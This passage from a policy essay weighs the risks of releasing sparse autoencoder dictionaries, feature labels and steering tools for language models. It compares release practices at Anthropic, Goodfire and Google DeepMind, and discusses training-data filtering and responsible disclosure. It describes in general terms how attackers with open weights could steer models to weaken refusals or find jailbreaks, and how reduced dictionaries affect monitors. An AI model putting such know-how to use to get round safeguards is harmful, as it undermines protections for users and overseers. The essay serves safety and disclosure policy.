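| Feature labels | Defender | Ideas for test prompts | A searchable list of features | Little without the dictionary |
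| | Attacker | Hints about what a monitor detects | A quick way to find a useful feature | Little without the dictionary |
| Dictionary | Defender | Almost nothing | A way to compare the features on offer | A ready-made tool for audits and monitoring |
| | Attacker | Almost nothing | Little beyond the features on offer | Ready-made directions |
| Steering interface | Defender | A way to test what causes a behaviour | Nothing new | Convenience |
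| | Attacker | Control of the features on offer | Nothing new | Convenience |
| Training code | Defender | Nothing | Nothing | A cheaper way to train a dictionary |
| | Attacker | Nothing | Nothing | The same, including for features that a publisher removed |
| Model weights | Defender | Full access for audits | Full access for audits | Nothing new |
| | Attacker | A private copy with no monitor | A private copy with no monitor | Nothing new |

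The value of a dictionary depends on who has the model's weights, because an encoder vector is useful only to someone who has an activation to multiply it by. If Anthropic published its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders could study how the directions are arranged, but they couldn't check a label or steer the model. Llama's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could do both with a dictionary for Llama.

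Labels and dictionaries are also more useful together. From the label "flattery" alone, a person with the weights learns only that there is a direction worth looking for. An unlabelled dictionary may contain that direction, but as one of many thousands of numbered vectors. Its owner can still label the vectors by running text through the model, which takes time and computing power but no secret knowledge.

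Releasing weights is also the hardest step to reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

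The order of releases matters for open-weight models because a developer that trains a sparse autoencoder before releasing the weights can look for faults and retrain the model while no one else has a copy.

### Three release practices

Anthropic, Goodfire and Google DeepMind made different choices about what to release.

| | Anthropic, 2024 | Goodfire, 2024–25 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
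| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet, closed | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, open-weight | Gemma 3, five sizes, open-weight |
| Dictionary | Withheld | Released after removing some features | Released, with no mention of removals |
| Steering by the public | None at publication | Hosted interface, since retired | Anyone with the weights, plus a public demonstration |
| Stated reason for limits | Safety and competition | Harmful content | None given |

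Anthropic published descriptions and sample texts for many features but kept the model closed. Templeton and colleagues write that the model is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. For the same reasons, they did not report its size, left the units off some graphs and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

They don't explain which reason applies to which omission. The model's size would seem to matter more to a rival company than to someone trying to misuse Claude. But a company that worries about acceleration may consider helping its rivals a safety problem, so outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

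*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warns that restrictions on openness can go further than security requires when the real motive is commercial. It recommends that anyone who adopts them state the reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. Anthropic gave its reasons, but in too little detail for others to evaluate. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits companies with significant advances in the field, but adds that they publish more selectively than academics and often have financial conflicts of interest.

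Goodfire worked with models whose weights Meta had already released. It opened its interface to Llama 3.3 70B on December 23, 2024, and eighteen days later announced downloadable dictionaries for that model and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the company released them to speed up progress in interpretability. The download page for the larger dictionary says Goodfire removed "toxic features" and directs users to the hosted service for the feature labels. That service has since closed, so people who download the dictionary may have to label its features themselves.

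Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the smaller model's dictionary and 3.5% from the larger model's. These figures include dead features, so they don't show how many of the removed features were harmful. A 30% cut from a dictionary of 100,000 features could remove 29,900 dead features and 100 harmful ones, or 20,000 dead and 10,000 harmful. The figures also don't show that the smaller model had more harmful features, because the share of dead features varies widely between dictionaries. It ranged from 2% to 65% across the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers could have learned much more about the filter from separate counts of dead and harmful features.

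Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues put the autoencoder weights on a public website under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them if they credit the source. Neither the technical paper nor the announcement mentions a filter for harmful features or assesses the risk of misuse. In the announcement, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team even uses a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails to show how researchers can see a model recognising a suspicious message.

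The research uses listed in the technical paper include both fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones. Developers have to find jailbreaks before they can fix them, but attackers would want to find them too. Google may have decided that the dictionaries added little risk because the Gemma weights were already public and the largest model has only 27 billion parameters. That would be a reasonable argument, but Google didn't make it, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the risk.

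Anthropic withheld Claude's weights, and outsiders cannot steer the model without them. Goodfire and Google added tools to models that anyone could already alter, so the difference between Goodfire's caution and Google's openness probably matters less to a determined attacker than it seems.

### Removing features from a dictionary

A dictionary describes a model but is not part of it, so deleting a feature from the dictionary leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a model represents bridges along the direction (1, 0) and French text along (0, 1), and a French text about a bridge produces the activation (2, 1). A full dictionary describes this activation as two units of bridge and one unit of French. If the publisher deletes the French feature, the dictionary shows only the two units of bridge, but the model still computes (2, 1) and writes French.

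Anyone with the weights can also train another dictionary. Goodfire's announcement gives much of the method, including the layers, the average number of active features and the training data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Goodfire traces the features it removed to parts of that collection, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. A new dictionary trained on the same conversations would probably contain similar features, though it might divide them differently, since two training runs on Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common.

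For Gemma Scope 2, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, covering several kinds of autoencoder for every layer of five models. But someone looking for one direction may need only one layer of one model, and may not need a dictionary at all. McDougall and colleagues describe autoencoder suites as resource-intensive compared with probes and steering vectors, and Barez and colleagues list simplicity and low compute requirements among the advantages of steering vectors. Removing a feature from a dictionary therefore mainly hinders people who can use a finished dictionary but can't follow instructions for finding the direction themselves.

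Removing features also hinders defenders. In the example, a monitor built from the reduced dictionary can't report French text, because its French feature is gone. Likewise, someone trying to detect criminal content would want the features that Goodfire removed. Goodfire recognised this and invited safety researchers to ask for the complete dictionaries. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath promises that each request will be evaluated carefully but gives no criteria. Access on request can work well for a few known researchers, but it depends on one company continuing to answer requests.

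Removing features is more effective on a hosted interface, where the operator decides which features a user can change. Goodfire's interface had a tool called AutoSteer, which chose features and set their strengths to produce behaviour the user requested. Without a filter, someone who knew nothing about interpretability might have asked for something harmful and received a suitable combination of features. Deleting those features blocked the easiest way to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

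The feature filter wasn't enough to make the interface safe, because features with harmless labels can also weaken a model's safeguards. McGrath writes that Goodfire filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs as well. An output filter can catch a harmful answer no matter which feature caused it.

All these measures would matter much more if a company offered steering on a closed model. Users would have no other way to alter the model's activations, and the company could remove any feature that turned out to be dangerous.

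### Whether open models are too weak to be dangerous

Goodfire argued in 2024 that its dictionaries were safe to release. It said that dictionaries for the leading open models did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. The company promised to track these risks and develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

The argument is sound in form, because steering can only bring out what a model has already learned. For Llama 3.3 70B, it is probably about as strong as it was in 2024, because the published weights haven't changed, although people can train the model further or connect it to better tools.

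It doesn't carry over to the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that such models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, whose developers already report approaching critical risk thresholds. More direct evidence comes from the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could carry out cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was well behind the leading American models but ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and set a new high for open-weight models.

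The same evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive tasks. A direction that weakens refusals would have given an attacker almost nothing on those tasks, because the model was hardly refusing. Goodfire's conclusion that a dictionary adds little risk may still be correct in such a case, but it is much less reassuring when the reason is that the safeguards already fail. If Moonshot strengthened the refusals, knowing the directions behind them would become more useful to attackers.

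An article in West Point's CTC Sentinel (2026) distinguishes a model's dangerous knowledge from its willingness to share it. The article recommends assuming that every frontier model will eventually have enough knowledge to give terrorists meaningful help unless the model is restrained. Steering changes a model's willingness, so it becomes more dangerous as the model's knowledge grows.

The Kimi K3 test covered hacking, while Goodfire was writing about biology and persuasion, so the 2024 premise may still hold for those subjects. But the test shows that it is no longer safe to assume in general that open models are too weak. Anyone who publishes a dictionary for a new model would need to test what that model can do.

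### Removing the capability itself

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. If they succeed, an attacker cannot bring it out by steering, however much they know about the model's features.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

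The precautions reduced the model's test score by a real but fairly small amount, from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor scored only 33%. The unrestricted version would have gained 57.5 percentage points over that model, and the precautions removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

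One possible reason is that the skill was already there. Maier writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could leave hacking out of the later stages but couldn't undo what the base model had learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, so a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

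Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to the most capable models, so it rises whenever they improve. A company can keep to it and still release an open-weight model far better at hacking than any previous one.

Filtering has worked better in some other fields. Casper and colleagues describe several studies in which removing text before the main stage of training greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and that it works less well on narrow topics and simple tendencies such as rudeness. They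 consider it an open question whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computers.

| | Removing features from a dictionary | Removing material from training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The tool | The model |
| Whom it affects | People who rely on that dictionary | Everyone who uses the model |
| How someone with the weights can undo it | Train another dictionary | Train the model on the missing material |
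| Cost to defenders | Fewer features to monitor | Less help with legitimate work in the same field |

Deleting a feature and filtering out a field of knowledge are both reversible, but filtering is usually harder to reverse. Restoring the missing knowledge requires suitable material, computing power and some skill at training models, while getting around a deleted feature requires only a direction that the model already has. Filtering has less of an advantage when it leaves most of the ability in place, as it did in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and steering can still affect whatever remains.

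### Interpretability and faster progress

Filtering and access limits address misuse but do little about the risk of acceleration. That risk led Hobbhahn and Chan to ask in 2023 whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability research at all.

"Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?" argues that the decision to publish a result depends on how easily it advances safety compared with capabilities. It recommends sharing results with a high potential to accelerate capabilities only with a small number of trusted people at first, and publishing the rest widely. It also predicts that a few decisions will matter far more than all the others. Publishing five minor results without causing harm is therefore weak evidence that a sixth, much more important one is safe to publish.

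A December 2022 paper, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, partly prompted their discussion. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier studied induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* used this idea to identify what state space models, a rival type of network, were failing to do, and introduced a version that did it better.

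The new *Hippos* design was attractive because it needs less computation than ordinary attention to handle long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other one, so for a text of n tokens, the work grows in proportion to n². In the *Hippos* design, it grows in proportion to n · log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, the work increases 10,000 times with ordinary attention but only about 167 times with the *Hippos* design. That reduction is useful to anyone building a more capable model.

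The case shows that interpretability can inspire work on capabilities, but other researchers might have found the same improvement without it, so we can't conclude that interpretability sped up the field. Chan later argued that none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models, and that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. Chan also cautioned that such advances last so rarely that a few years without a lasting one are weak evidence about the next, which could have a large effect.

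Since then, more efficient kinds of attention have reached leading models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three out of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 keep a memory of fixed size instead of comparing each new token with all the previous ones. In an experimental model from 2025, the same mechanism cut memory use by up to 75%. This makes it harder to dismiss the *Hippos* paper as a dead end. But there is no evidence that Moonshot's design came from interpretability research, and engineers had been trying for years to reduce the compute and memory that attention uses.

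Critics of open publication argued that an insight useful for both safety and capabilities will mostly serve capabilities, because improving models is easier than making them safe and more people work on it. One reply was that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could matter a great deal. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle this.

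Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large interpretability community whose members would share results freely, but only with one another, and would promise not to use them to build stronger models. Others doubted that this could work. When someone asked how a closed circle could extend beyond a single organisation, a supporter had no good answer for independent researchers and small groups. Neel Nanda thought that barriers to publication would damage a young field that needed more people. Nanda and Stephen Casper both suggested that deciding whether to do the research matters more than deciding whether to publish it, since research that is too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing.

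Sparse autoencoders are probably not the most worrying case. One participant thought a fundamental insight into how transformers store information was more likely to lead to better designs than a sparse coding scheme, which describes a finished model's activations. That is plausible, but autoencoders could still contribute to acceleration. Qwen-Scope's developers, for example, present features as a way to improve models.

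Concerns about misuse and concerns about acceleration can lead to opposite decisions about publishing the same result. A detailed account of how one open-weight model refuses requests could help people remove its safeguards but would hardly help anyone build a better model. A general theory of how transformers store concepts could help every developer but would not immediately help someone who wants a harmful answer. A publication policy that treats all interpretability research alike will therefore be too strict with some of it or too lenient with the rest.

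### Openness with responsible disclosure

Barez and colleagues argue that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research as a field. They say openness lets independent researchers check and repeat results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They also recommend that researchers weigh the possible harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes withhold them. This is compatible with their opposition to restrictions on the field, since it applies only to particular findings.

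The history of sparse autoencoders supports the case for openness. Chanin and colleagues could show that absorption was widespread because they could test hundreds of autoencoders that others had published. Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary to look for a hidden objective in an altered Llama model. By contrast, the online critic of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet had only a graph and the examples that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Anthropic's restrictions protected a commercial model but made its feature labels harder to check.

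Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find failures in a deployed model work with its developer to fix them before publishing the details. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool that uses sparse autoencoders to examine how models refuse dangerous biology requests, shows how researchers can apply this rule. Its creators acknowledge that attackers could misuse the tool. They require a signed declaration for access to the most sensitive test material, and their licence forbids harmful applications. They published their own findings openly because anyone could observe the same behaviour through ordinary testing, but they recommend that anyone who discovers a new internal weakness tell the model's developer first.

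The licence is probably the weakest of these protections, since a person planning a serious crime is unlikely to respect it. It may still influence companies and universities, which have more to lose from a lawsuit. The signed declaration is stronger if somebody checks who is signing.

Researchers can also publish a result without the details that make it easy to reuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models resist jailbreaks, reports the overall results and describes the method, but withholds the exact prompts, the code and the detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the underlying evidence. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, also consulted companies and other interested groups before publication. This can uncover risks that the researchers missed, although companies whose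 models did badly may have their own reasons to prefer less detail.

Interpretability researchers could similarly report that one feature strongly affects a model's refusals, describe the size of the effect and its side effects, and let auditors verify the result, while keeping the feature's number and direction out of the paper. If the dictionary is public, a skilled reader could still find the feature by repeating the search. Withholding these details would mainly delay less skilled people, and would help most before somebody else publishes them.

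A hosted interface could serve as a trial before a wider release. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses whether central access, where customers use a system without receiving its technical details, could limit misuse while keeping the benefits. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend that developers offer partial access to a model before releasing its weights, so that they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. Goodfire followed this order with its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, but the wider release came eighteen days after the hosted interface, which left little time to learn how people might misuse it.

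Advance notice to the developer has less effect once the weights are public. The companies that run the model in their own products may then need the warning most, because they can add a separate monitor or switch to another model. A researcher can't quietly notify all of them, since nobody has a complete list. A short public warning that leaves out the direction would reach more of them, but attackers would also learn from it that there is something to look for.
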